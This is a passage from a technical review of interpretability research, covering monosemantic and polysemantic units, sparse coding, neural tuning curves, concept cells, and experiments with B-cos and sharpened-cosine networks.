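In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger tested whether training could produce units with single meanings without changing the type of unit. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, and a layer of ReLU units, usually 1,024 of them, had to help recover the features. Each feature was present in one input out of 64, so eight were active on average. The compression put the layer's input in superposition, but the layer had more units than there were features.

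They measured how monosemantic a unit was by activating each feature alone and dividing the unit's largest response by the sum of its positive responses. They called a unit monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999, meaning that its positive responses to the other 511 features added up to less than about a thousandth of its largest response. They describe the threshold as arbitrary.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit, five had two, and the remaining four had units with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. We therefore can't tell from a low loss whether a network's units are monosemantic, and making them monosemantic need not reduce accuracy.

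The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic units had positive ones. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1, so that no unit responded at first, and let the biases decay slowly until units began to activate and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. With the usual 1,024 units, this method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with no loss in performance.

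The effect of negative starting biases on loss depended on the number of units. With 16 to 128 units, networks that started with negative biases reached the same loss as those that started with biases near zero. They did slightly worse with 256 to 512 units, and better when there were more units than the 512 features. A penalty on the sum of the activations produced a similar number of monosemantic units, but too strong a penalty harmed performance. Adding units also made networks more monosemantic but required more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that densely connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

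Even the most monosemantic networks kept about as many polysemantic units as input dimensions: 33 units for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. These units mainly computed a linear correction to the output. Monosemanticity also depended on sparsity, and almost no monosemantic units were left once the average number of active features reached about twice the number of input dimensions. The method needed adjustment for other tasks. When the network had to compute absolute values, for example, negative starting biases worked only with a higher learning rate or slower decay.

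A negative bias narrows a unit's response, as an exponent does, so these results give some support to the hope that narrow units learn single meanings. They also fit the distinction between reading and storing, because each successful unit read one feature from an input that contained many, and there were enough units for every feature to have its own.

The ratio is a poor way to compare units with different exponents. A unit that responds at 1 to one feature and at 0.05 to each of ten others scores 0.67. Raising its responses to the fourth power increases the score to 0.9999, well past the threshold, without changing how the unit ranks the features. A halfway unit, by contrast, scores 0.5 at every exponent.

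### Polysemantic units by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) explains how units can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes favour the same unit for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. Both regularisation, a penalty that favours simple solutions, and noise in the units can cause this.

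Such accidents should produce roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic units in a network with n features and m units. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting out most strongly connected to the same unit. In half of these cases the two connections have opposite signs, so a later ReLU can keep the features apart and nothing pushes them onto different units. With 256 features, this gives about 64 polysemantic units if there are 256 units, but only four if there are 4,096. The estimate assumes that features rarely occur together. If they often did, the errors from sharing a unit would push them onto different units.

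This is the kind of polysemanticity that an exponent seems most likely to reduce. It arises by accident because units compete for each feature, and one unit can end up representing two. An exponent above 2 makes features compete within each unit, because the gain from increasing a weight then grows more than proportionally with the weight, so the stronger feature's weight outgrows the others. This too is an inference from the formula, and it assumes that training benefits from larger responses to single features.

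### A trained model with an adjustable power

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, directly varied a power, but applied it to dot products rather than cosines. An associative memory stores patterns and retrieves the one that best matches a damaged or incomplete input. Their version takes the dot product of the input with each stored pattern, raises it to the chosen power, and adds up the results. When the power is 2, this is the ordinary Hopfield network, the standard model of associative memory.

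In this setting, sharper matching through a higher power n can make it possible to store far more overlapping patterns than there are dimensions. With 100 neurons, the theoretical limit for storage without errors is about 11 random patterns at n = 2, about 360 at n = 3 and about 7,240 at n = 4. *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory* (2025) attributes this to the nonlinearity suppressing the weaker overlaps, as with the pentagon.

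Krotov and Hopfield also trained the model to classify handwritten digits, using 2,000 stored patterns learned from the data. In this form, the model is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, where each pattern is a unit's weight vector and the activation function is a ReLU raised to the power n − 1. At n = 2 or 3, the learned patterns did not look like digits, and most of them supported three to five different classes. At n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% supported only one class. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, one unit contributed the most to the decision and every other unit contributed less than 90% as much.

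The same change in the power increased the storage capacity for random patterns and made units in the trained classifier more specialised. However, a unit that supports only one class is not necessarily monosemantic. A prototype unit that matches a whole 7 responds to a particular combination of strokes, while a unit that supports four classes may respond to a single stroke that all four contain. The prototype unit is therefore the more polysemantic of the two if strokes are the features, but close to monosemantic if whole digits are.

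The review *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) treats the shift as a change of algorithm, from several stored directions working together to one that dominates. But prototypes can also form without a high power. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) reports them in the ordinary Hopfield network, at the power where Krotov and Hopfield had seen only shared features.

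## Sparse coding and the tuning of biological neurons

In Krotov and Hopfield's classifier, a high power let the best-matching pattern dominate the decision, but each unit still computed its match independently. Sparse coding, a 1990s model of the visual cortex, makes the units compete, so each template responds only to the part of the input that other templates have not accounted for.

### A code with few active elements

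Simple cells, a type of neuron in the first visual area of the cortex (V1), respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), asked whether such cells could follow from a single assumption about natural images, namely that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any one of them. They model a small image patch I as a weighted sum of templates φᵢ, which they call basis functions. The coefficients aᵢ change from image to image and minimise

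E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, with weight λ. For S, Olshausen and Field tried functions such as |a| and log(1 + a²), with similar results. The penalty favours activity concentrated in a few coefficients. With log(1 + a²), for example, the penalty is 0.69 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), which have the same sum of squares.

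Learning alternates between two steps. First, the coefficients settle for the current images. Then each template moves slightly, in proportion to its coefficient, towards the part of the image that the templates together failed to reconstruct. On artificial images built from known sparse elements, this procedure recovered the elements even when they overlapped.

Olshausen and Field then trained 192 templates on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. Nearly all of the templates became small oriented edges or stripes, each at its own place and scale. On average, each template covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 for real simple cells, and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 2 for the cells. Principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible, spread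 over the whole patch instead, and most didn't resemble the receptive field of any known cell.

Readable templates therefore emerged without any exponent, although a filter had first largely whitened the photographs. Whitening removes the correlations that make a copy of the signal the wrong template. Olshausen and Field also mapped each unit's response to single spots of light and found that the maps closely resembled the templates. They attribute the main difference to the penalty, which made units more selective than their templates alone would make them.

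### Explaining away

That extra selectivity comes from the way the coefficients settle. Each one changes at the rate

φᵢ·I − Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ) aⱼ − λ S′(aᵢ)

up to constant factors. The first term is the ordinary dot product of template and input. The second subtracts whatever the active templates already account for, in proportion to their overlap with template i. This subtraction is called explaining away, because evidence for one template stops counting once another template has explained it.

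In 2008 Christopher Rozell and colleagues implemented sparse coding as a simple circuit, the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit charges up towards its dot product with the input and outputs nothing until its charge passes a threshold λ. Above the threshold, it outputs the excess and inhibits every other unit by that output times the overlap between the two units. When the sparsity penalty is S(a) = |a|, the circuit settles at the minimum of the sparse coding objective.

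Suppose two templates of length 1 overlap by 0.6 and the input equals the first. If the units match the input independently, they output 1 and 0.6, and squaring changes these outputs to 1 and 0.36. In the competitive circuit with a threshold of 0.1, unit 1 settles at 0.9 and inhibits unit 2 by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This leaves unit 2 with a drive of 0.06, which is below the threshold, so its output is exactly 0. The penalty causes unit 1's shortfall of 0.1, which shrinks with λ. The table adds two mixed inputs and gives the outputs of both units.

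| Input | Dot product | B-cos, B = 2 | Sparse coding, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 1, 0.60 | 1, 0.36 | 0.90, 0 |
| φ₁ + φ₂ | 1.60, 1.60 | 1.43, 1.43 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| φ₁ + 0.2 φ₂ | 1.12, 0.80 | 1.11, 0.57 | 0.94, 0.14 |

In the last row, the second B-cos unit outputs 0.57. It would give the same output for 1.57 φ₁, an input that contains none of its own feature. The unit's output alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't depend on how much of the input the first template already accounts for. Reducing the false response to φ₁ below 0.1 requires a B of about 4.5. At that setting, a unit's response to its own feature falls to 0.30 when an equally strong feature at right angles is also present.

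With only two templates, the decorrelating weights from multiuser communication would also give exactly 1 and 0. Competition is more useful when templates outnumber dimensions and no linear weights can cancel all the interference. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, where the penalty selects among many possible descriptions of the same image.

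The selection is reliable only if few features are active. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard guarantee from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With k active features out of n, perfect recovery needs on the order of k ln(n/k) units and directions that roughly preserve the distances between sparse inputs.

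The pentagon breaks this condition when two non-neighbouring features are present, because their sum points along the absent feature between them. Representing the input with that one feature takes much less activity than using the two present ones, so sparse coding activates the absent feature and silences the other two. Independent ordinary units would still respond weakly to the two present features.

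A similar error can occur without crowding. If the dictionary contains a third template that points along φ₁ + φ₂, sparse coding describes this input with one coefficient of about 1.79 instead of two of about 1, so the units for φ₁ and φ₂ are inactive although both features are present. Sparse autoencoders, which apply much the same objective to a network's activations, show this behaviour when a latent for "short" activates in place of the one for words beginning with S.

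Competition also makes a network harder to audit. A B-cos unit's output depends only on the input and the unit's own weights, but an entry of a sparse code can be zero because of any template that overlaps with its own, so an auditor has to know those templates too.

### What a power does to a tuning curve

Neuroscientists describe a neuron's selectivity with a tuning curve, a plot of its average response against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. Many tuning curves are roughly Gaussian. Raising one to the power B gives

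[exp(−(s − s₀)²/2σ²)]^B = exp(−(s − s₀)²/2(σ/√B)²)

so the curve keeps its peak at s₀ while its width falls from σ to σ/√B. A power of 4 halves the width.

B-cos units follow almost the same rule. For small angles, cos θ is close to exp(−θ²/2), so cos θ to the power B is close to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√B radians. The half-maximum of this Gaussian is within 3 degrees of the true value at B = 2 and within 1 degree at B = 10.

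Suppose a neuron's tuning curve has two well-separated peaks for two unrelated stimuli. Raising the curve to a power leaves both peaks where they are and only magnifies any existing relative difference in height, as with the outputs of two B-cos units.

| B | Width, starting from 20° | Second peak if equal to the first | Second peak if it starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 14° | 1 | 0.64 |
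| 4 | 10° | 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 6.3° | 1 | 0.11 |

An experimenter who counts only responses above 0.2 would find two meanings at B = 4 and one at B = 10, although the neuron's responses rank the stimuli in the same order at both values.

Models of the primary visual cortex (V1) often compute a simple cell's firing rate by raising its input to a power greater than 1. Kenneth Miller and Todd Troyer showed in 2002 how this power law can arise from a simple firing threshold. Random fluctuations sometimes push a neuron's voltage over the threshold even when its input is weak, so its firing rate, averaged over many trials, grows approximately as a power of its average voltage.

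They also proved that only a power law preserves the shape of tuning at every contrast. If a stimulus of contrast c produces the input c f(s), raising that input to the power B gives c^B f(s)^B, which has the same shape for every c. With a hard threshold, tuning widens as contrast increases. For example, if the input has a tuning width of 20 degrees and the threshold is half its peak, a neuron fires for angles within 24 degrees of its preferred one, and doubling the contrast widens this to 33 degrees. The exponent in these models therefore accounts for narrow tuning that is stable across contrasts, but it isn't evidence about how many things a neuron represents.

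### A circuit that computes a cosine

Minjoon Kouh and Tomaso Poggio proposed in 2008 that one type of cortical circuit could carry out several of the operations that neuroscientists had attributed to visual neurons. Its output is

y = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ^p / (k + (Σᵢ xᵢ^q)^r)

where the xᵢ are the firing rates of the input neurons and k is a small constant. The denominator stands for inhibition from a pool of neurons that sums up the overall activity.

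With p = 1, q = 2 and r = 1/2, the formula becomes w·x / (k + |x|). For weights of length 1, this is sharpened cosine similarity with an exponent of 1 and k as the small constant. The response is highest when the pattern of input rates is proportional to the weights. It is also closely related to Gaussian tuning. If x and w both have length 1, then |x − w|² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so a Gaussian of the distance between them ranks inputs in the same order as the cosine.

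In *Biophysical Models of Neural Computation*, Knoblich, Bouvrie and Poggio (2007) designed circuits of a few hundred simulated neurons that compute a normalised dot product under realistic limits on timing and accuracy. This makes it plausible that the cortex could match templates by angle, but it does not establish that particular neurons do so.

Kouh and Poggio's exponents apply to each input separately, or to the pool, whereas B applies to the finished match, so other settings of the exponents change what the circuit computes. With p = 3, q = 2, r = 1 and equal weights of 1, the circuit approximates the largest of its inputs. For example, rates of 3 and 1 give 28/10 = 2.8 when k is negligible. Such a neuron responds when any one of its inputs is active. In the models of object recognition that Kouh and Poggio had in mind, it pools detectors for the same shape at different positions, so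 it keeps one meaning while responding to more images. The same formula would produce a polysemantic neuron if the pooled detectors had nothing in common, so the neuron's meaning depends on its connections, which the exponents do not specify.

### Concept cells

The best-known candidates for biological neurons with a single meaning are in the medial temporal lobe, a region around the hippocampus that is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from this region in eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. In a later session, they showed several views of whatever had produced a response.

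Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these units responded to 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of these responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and gave no significant response to any other picture. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A photograph and a string of letters have almost no pixels in common, so if this cell matches a template, earlier stages must have converted both into similar inputs.

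The test for these 51 cells used the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms as a response threshold varies. The curve depends only on the order of the responses, so raising them to a power could not improve a cell's score. The score is therefore better evidence of a consistent preference than the narrowness of the responses.

The study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues is weaker evidence that each unit has a single meaning. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of the eight recordings combined several nearby neurons, which may explain some of the mixing, but the other two were of single neurons. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also point out that a half-hour session covers a tiny part of what a patient can recognise, and that finding a picture a cell responds to so quickly suggests each cell may represent more than one class of images.

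A rough calculation suggests that these cells each respond to more than one thing. If a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to exactly one, then a set of 94 pictures should activate about 1% of cells. In the recordings, the share was 13%. The comparison is loose because many of the pictures were chosen to suit the patient, later sessions repeated pictures that had already produced responses, and many recordings combined several neurons. But these factors would need to have a large effect to explain the difference.

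What such cells represent can also depend on the person's task. Donoghue (2023) compared the same neurons in a memory task and a navigation task. A significant number responded to stimuli in both, but others changed, including cells that responded to pictures in the memory task and to an item's position in a sequence in the navigation task. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found more separation. One population represents the item, another represents the context, and their coordinated activity supports memory for an item in its context. The brain can therefore use separate units for separate variables, at least for this kind of memory.

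### Neurons that need several meanings

In the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control behaviour, many neurons respond to combinations of variables such as the stimulus, the task and the current rule. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) treats it as the counterpart of polysemanticity. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that mixed selectivity is useful, based on recordings from monkeys remembering sequences of objects. They could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect. The population's activity was also high-dimensional, meaning that it varied in many independent ways, and the number of dimensions dropped sharply when the monkeys made errors.

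Dimensions matter even in a task with only two cues. Let a and b be 1 when their cues are present and 0 otherwise, and suppose an animal must respond to either cue alone but not to both. No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold can do this. Adding a neuron that outputs a + b doesn't help, because a weighted sum can already include a + b. A neuron that responds disproportionately to the combination makes the task solvable. If it outputs ab, the animal can respond whenever a + b − 2ab equals 1.

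The halfway B-cos unit from the rotated pair is a neuron of this type. At B = 1 it is a plain sum of the two features, so it is redundant. At B = 2 it outputs 0.5 for either feature alone and 1.41 for both, which makes it useful because a later unit can compute the rule as 3.41(a + b) − 4.83 times that output. When a task depends on combinations of features, training may therefore favor mixed units, which would counteract the preference for single features at high B.

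A unit tuned to a combination of features has a single meaning only if the combination counts as one feature. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) hold that a mixed-selectivity neuron has no meaning in isolation, and that we can tell what it encodes only from the activity of other neurons.

Researchers still disagree about how common the useful kind of mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas it compares. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports that in monkeys comparing numbers, some neurons responded only to a number or only to the decision, while others responded to various combinations. These findings make it hard to argue that a capable brain needs every neuron to have one meaning.

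Longon and colleagues also tested whether separating an artificial network's features makes it match the brain better. They predicted human brain responses to photographs from the activity of image networks, and the predictions improved when they used SAE latents instead of the networks' units. But each brain measurement pooled the activity of many neurons, so the improvement doesn't show whether single neurons represent single features.

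### Monkey neurons described in words

The largest recent test of whether people can describe single visual neurons is *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), which covers 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in macaque V4, a mid-level visual area. The researchers used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's firing from an image. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and took the 15 that activated each neuron most. For neurons with enough baseline activity for an image to suppress, they also took the 15 that activated each one least. A language model captioned these photographs and condensed the captions into a short description of what excites or suppresses the neuron.

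To test a description, Lad and colleagues used an image generator to produce new pictures from it, then searched over rotations, sizes and positions to fit the pictures to the neuron. The twin then predicted the neuron's response. As a control, they ran the same search on random photographs. The table gives the share of neurons whose best picture reached each threshold in the distribution of responses to natural images.

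| Area and threshold | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions of V1 neurons mention edges, contrast and stripe spacing, as expected from decades of earlier work. The V4 descriptions combine form, colour and texture. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to glossy, round, eye-like shapes.

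Lad and colleagues conclude that interpretable single neurons are more common than the field has traditionally thought. Their figures come from the twins, though, and no monkey saw the generated pictures. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from similar photographs, which may inflate their agreement. The control with random photographs shows that this overlap cannot fully explain the agreement, but it does not show that the descriptions hold for other kinds of images.

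The main difficulty in using the test to judge whether a neuron has a single meaning is that it checks only whether pictures fitting the description activate the neuron, not what else does. Suppose a neuron responds at 1 to eyes and at 0.8 to wheels. The top 15 photographs out of 1.2 million could all show eyes. The description would then mention only eyes, generated pictures of eyes would pass the 99th percentile, and the test would miss the response to wheels.

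The same data also show that a neuron can be describable without being narrowly tuned. Lad and colleagues classed 166 of the 205 V4 neurons and 343 of the 438 V1 neurons as non-sparse, meaning that their responses to natural images are graded and vary roughly linearly with how closely an image resembles both what excites them and what suppresses them. Around four-fifths of these neurons are therefore broadly tuned, yet the descriptions of what excites them still passed the test in nearly every case.

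Selective tuning in the brain is therefore weak evidence for the claim about artificial units. Concept cells make it credible that a capable system can contain highly selective units, and the cortical circuit models make normalised matching a plausible operation. But testing the claim requires varying the sharpness of a neuron's response while holding its inputs and learning fixed, and none of these recordings did that.

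## Experiments that make units more selective

Artificial networks, unlike brain recordings, allow a controlled test in which an engineer changes how sharply every unit is tuned, retrains the network on the same data and sees what else changes. Several groups have done this, mostly with image classifiers, but they measured accuracy and the quality of explanations, not how many features each unit responds to.

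### Why training aligns B-cos weights with inputs

Böhle and colleagues expect B-cos training to align weights with inputs, an effect they call alignment pressure. The length of a B-cos unit's input limits its output, so a network of these units also has a maximum output for each input. The network reaches that maximum only if every unit's weights are fully aligned with that unit's input.

Imperfect alignment between units and their inputs reduces the output at each layer, and these reductions multiply. If every unit in a nine-layer network has a cosine of 0.9 with its input, the final output is 39% of the maximum at B = 1, 15% at B = 2 and 9% at B = 2.5. Raising every cosine to 0.95 multiplies the output by 1.6 at B = 1 and by 2.6 at B = 2, so better alignment increases the output by a larger factor when B is higher.

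This matters only if training rewards large outputs. Böhle and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It converts the network's score z for a class into the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−z/T − b))

where T and b are fixed numbers. For the correct class, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it keeps falling as the score rises. With C classes, b is log(1/(C − 1)), which gives a score of 0 a probability of 1/C. If a network with ten classes outputs 0 for all of them, its loss is 2.30 for the correct class and 0.11 for each of the nine wrong ones. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from raising the correct class's score.

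The loss also rewards strongly negative scores for wrong classes, so some networks learned to raise the scores of all classes using the edges of the image, then lower the wrong ones using the object. Böhle and colleagues changed the training target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, which made 0 the best score for a wrong class. The networks then used objects mainly as evidence for the correct class. The loss, as well as the exponent, therefore affects what B-cos weights learn.

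Böhle and colleagues add normalisation layers to their larger networks, which weakens the argument from the bound. Batch normalisation divides a unit's output by its spread across inputs and then multiplies it by a trained factor, so a network can strengthen a unit's signal without aligning its weights. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that the length of the weights makes no difference when such a layer follows. They converted ordinary pretrained networks into B-cos networks by removing the biases, raising B from 1 to 2 and continuing training, without fixing the length of the weights. The explanations scored about as well as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch, so the fixed length does not seem essential.

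Alignment pressure also pushes units towards whole inputs, which usually contain several features. It favours a single feature only under conditions such as those worked out earlier, where B is above 2 and features seldom occur together.

### The grid pointing game

Böhle and colleagues judge their explanations with the grid pointing game. They take images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, and arrange nine of them, all from different classes, in a 3-by-3 grid. The explanation method then has to show which pixels raised the score of one of the classes. The localisation score is

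positive attribution inside that class's image / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect explanation scores 100%, and one that spreads credit evenly scores 11%. The test for vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) uses 2-by-2 grids, where an even spread scores 25%.

An accurate explanation can still get a low score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the example of a grid with two dogs of different classes. Features of one dog can raise the network's score for the other dog's class, and an accurate explanation would show this but be marked down for it. The later version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), therefore treats faithfulness to the network as a separate property that needs its own tests.

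The localisation score also doesn't measure how many meanings a unit has. For example, with the rotated pair of units, a class score of 0.71 times unit 1 minus 0.71 times unit 2 recovers the strength of feature 1. If one image in the grid contains feature 1 and another contains feature 2, then in the image with feature 2, unit 1 contributes +0.5 and unit 2 contributes −0.5. The attribution there is zero, so the localisation score is 100%, the same as two monosemantic units would get.

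### Raising B in small networks

The most direct test of the exponent B used CIFAR-10 and a network with nine convolutional layers and no normalisation, so the argument from the bound applies in full. Such a network would be entirely linear at B = 1, so to include that value, Böhle and colleagues gave each unit two weight vectors and passed on the larger of the two outputs (MaxOut).

| B | Accuracy (%) | Change from B = 1 (points) |
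|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 93.8 | +0.3 |
| 1.5 | 93.7 | +0.2 |
| 1.75 | 93.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 93.2 | −0.3 |
| 2.25 | 92.6 | −0.9 |
| 2.5 | 92.4 | −1.1 |

Accuracy was highest at B = 1.25 and was 1.4 percentage points lower at B = 2.5. For comparison, ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network, reaches 93.0%. As B increased, localisation scores rose significantly, and the linear map that summarises the network for a given image looked more like the object in the image, such as a horse or a car.

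Some of the rise in localisation may not come from what the weights learned. When a B-cos unit is written as a linear map, its weights are multiplied by |cos θ|^(B−1), which shrinks the contribution of poorly matched units even if training leaves the weights unchanged. Pictures of the linear maps include the same factor. Cosines between inputs and weights are better evidence of learning. *B-cos LM* (2025) reports that in language models these cosines were generally higher at B = 1.5 and 2.5 than at B = 1, although some input-weight pairs were very poorly aligned at 2.5.

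MaxOut also makes this sweep a poor test of whether each unit has a single meaning, because a unit with two weight vectors can match two unrelated patterns, even if each match is sharp.

### Accuracy and localisation on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows B-cos versions of several standard networks, with the change in accuracy from the ordinary version in percentage points. It also gives localisation scores for the B-cos explanation and for integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method that works on any network. The ConvNeXt networks, a recent convolutional design, were trained for longer than the others.

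| Network | B-cos accuracy (%) | Change | B-cos explanation (%) | Integrated gradients, B-cos network (%) | Integrated gradients, ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | −0.2 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | −0.8 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5 | −5.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 79.7 | −4.4 | 81.4 | 46.2 | 26.8 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0 | −10.3 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
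| Vision transformer, small | 69.2 | −5.2 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.1 | −0.7 | 74.0 | 56.3 | 41.8 |
| Tiny, with four convolutional layers first | 67.3 | −5.3 | 86.8 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
| Large, with four convolutional layers first | 77.8 | −0.1 | 87.3 | 57.4 | 42.0 |

The B-cos versions of the older convolutional networks and the large transformers are slightly less accurate than the originals, while those of small transformers and ConvNeXt are substantially less accurate. Böhle and colleagues attribute the ConvNeXt losses partly to a training recipe that its designers had tuned for the original network. Some of the accuracy losses may also come from removing biases rather than from the exponent. The B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 that Böhle and colleagues trained without biases.

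For ResNet-50, localisation rises from 26.9% to 90.2%, but the two scores come from different explanation methods as well as different networks. With integrated gradients applied to both networks, the score rises from 26.9% to 57.5%, which is a little under half of the total gain. The B-cos networks also differ in their biases, loss and colour encoding, so even this smaller gain is not due to the exponent alone.

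Other design choices also strongly affect localisation. Adding four convolutional layers to the front of the tiny transformer raised its localisation score by 17 points. A longer training schedule for ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 75.9% to 79.5% but lowered localisation from 90.2% to 86.2%.

Photographs rarely come with labels showing which pixels should matter. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) avoided this problem by using graphs in which the parts that determine the class are known. These included molecules whose class depends on which halogen atoms are attached to a ring and where, so the eight relevant atoms are known. The B-cos networks identified the relevant parts more accurately than the existing methods tested, though their predictions were slightly less accurate. This is stronger evidence that the explanations find what matters, but it too concerns the output of the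 whole network.

The evidence on single units from these experiments is mainly pictures. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele show the 14 images that most strongly activate each of 16 units in one layer of a DenseNet-121. They conclude that all 16 seem to represent specific concepts, such as faces, snouts, water or grass. But they chose these units from the 20 with the highest activations in the layer, and a unit's strongest images can leave out a second concept it responds to, as with the monkey neurons. Consistency scores for individual channels test more directly whether a unit is specific to one concept.

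### Sharpened cosine similarity in place of convolution

Wu and colleagues replaced the convolutions in six networks with sharpened cosine similarity and trained them on CIFAR-10. Five were small designs from Rohrer's collection, and the sixth was ResNet-18, trained on enlarged images. They also tested a sharpened dot product, which raises the dot product to a power without dividing by any lengths, to separate the effect of the exponent from that of normalisation. The networks learned the exponent p during training.

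The table gives the accuracy of the best variant of each type, in per cent.

| Network | Convolution | Sharpened cosine | Sharpened dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 parameters | 76.1 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| 47,000 parameters | 79.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| 68,000 parameters | 83.6 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| 100,000 parameters | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| 583,000 parameters | 85.9 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9 | 92.2 | training failed |

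Sharpened cosine similarity did not consistently improve accuracy, and the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. In an earlier run with different starting weights, the convolutional network with 100,000 parameters reached only 80.3% accuracy.

The exponent did make activation functions largely unnecessary. In that earlier run, removing the ReLU lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 73.0% in the convolutional network, but only from 80.3% to 78.7% in the sharpened cosine network. When Wu and colleagues fixed p at 1, which leaves a plain cosine, the network reached 76.0% with a ReLU and 56.6% without one. They conclude that the exponent acts as an activation function.

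The case for interpretability is based on saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the output. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the convolutional network's map was scattered, while the sharpened cosine network's map followed the aircraft's triangular shape. Maps from the sharpened dot product looked more like the sharpened cosine maps than the convolutional ones, so Wu and colleagues attribute the maps' sparsity to the exponent rather than the normalisation.

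They judged the maps by eye, and some of their examples don't fit the pattern. For one fighter jet, the maps from three sharpened dot product networks highlighted the wing and stabiliser, but those from the convolutional and sharpened cosine networks highlighted nothing recognisable. In the largest of the small networks, all three types produced similar maps of a bird. For a ship, the sharpened dot product map was very sparse and concentrated on a corner of the image for no obvious reason.

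The formula alone can also make maps sparse. The derivative of u^p is p u^(p−1), so at p = 2 a unit whose match is 0.1 passes on a tenth as much of the gradient as a unit whose match is 1. Ordinary ReLU units pass on the same amount whenever they are active. The exponent therefore concentrates the map on pixels that feed strongly matched units, even if every unit is as polysemantic as before.

Wu and colleagues reasoned that networks with more interpretable representations should be harder to fool. They tested this with adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels slightly to make a network misclassify it. In their first experiments, sharpened cosine networks lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional ones as the attacks grew stronger.

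The advantage did not replicate consistently. In the other small networks, and in the 100,000-parameter network with new starting weights, the most robust variants had poor accuracy to begin with, sometimes no better than guessing. The remaining variants of the 100,000-parameter network did not differ significantly. In ResNet-18 with enlarged images, convolution was more robust than sharpened cosine similarity without batch normalisation, but slightly less robust with it.

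### Neural-matter networks

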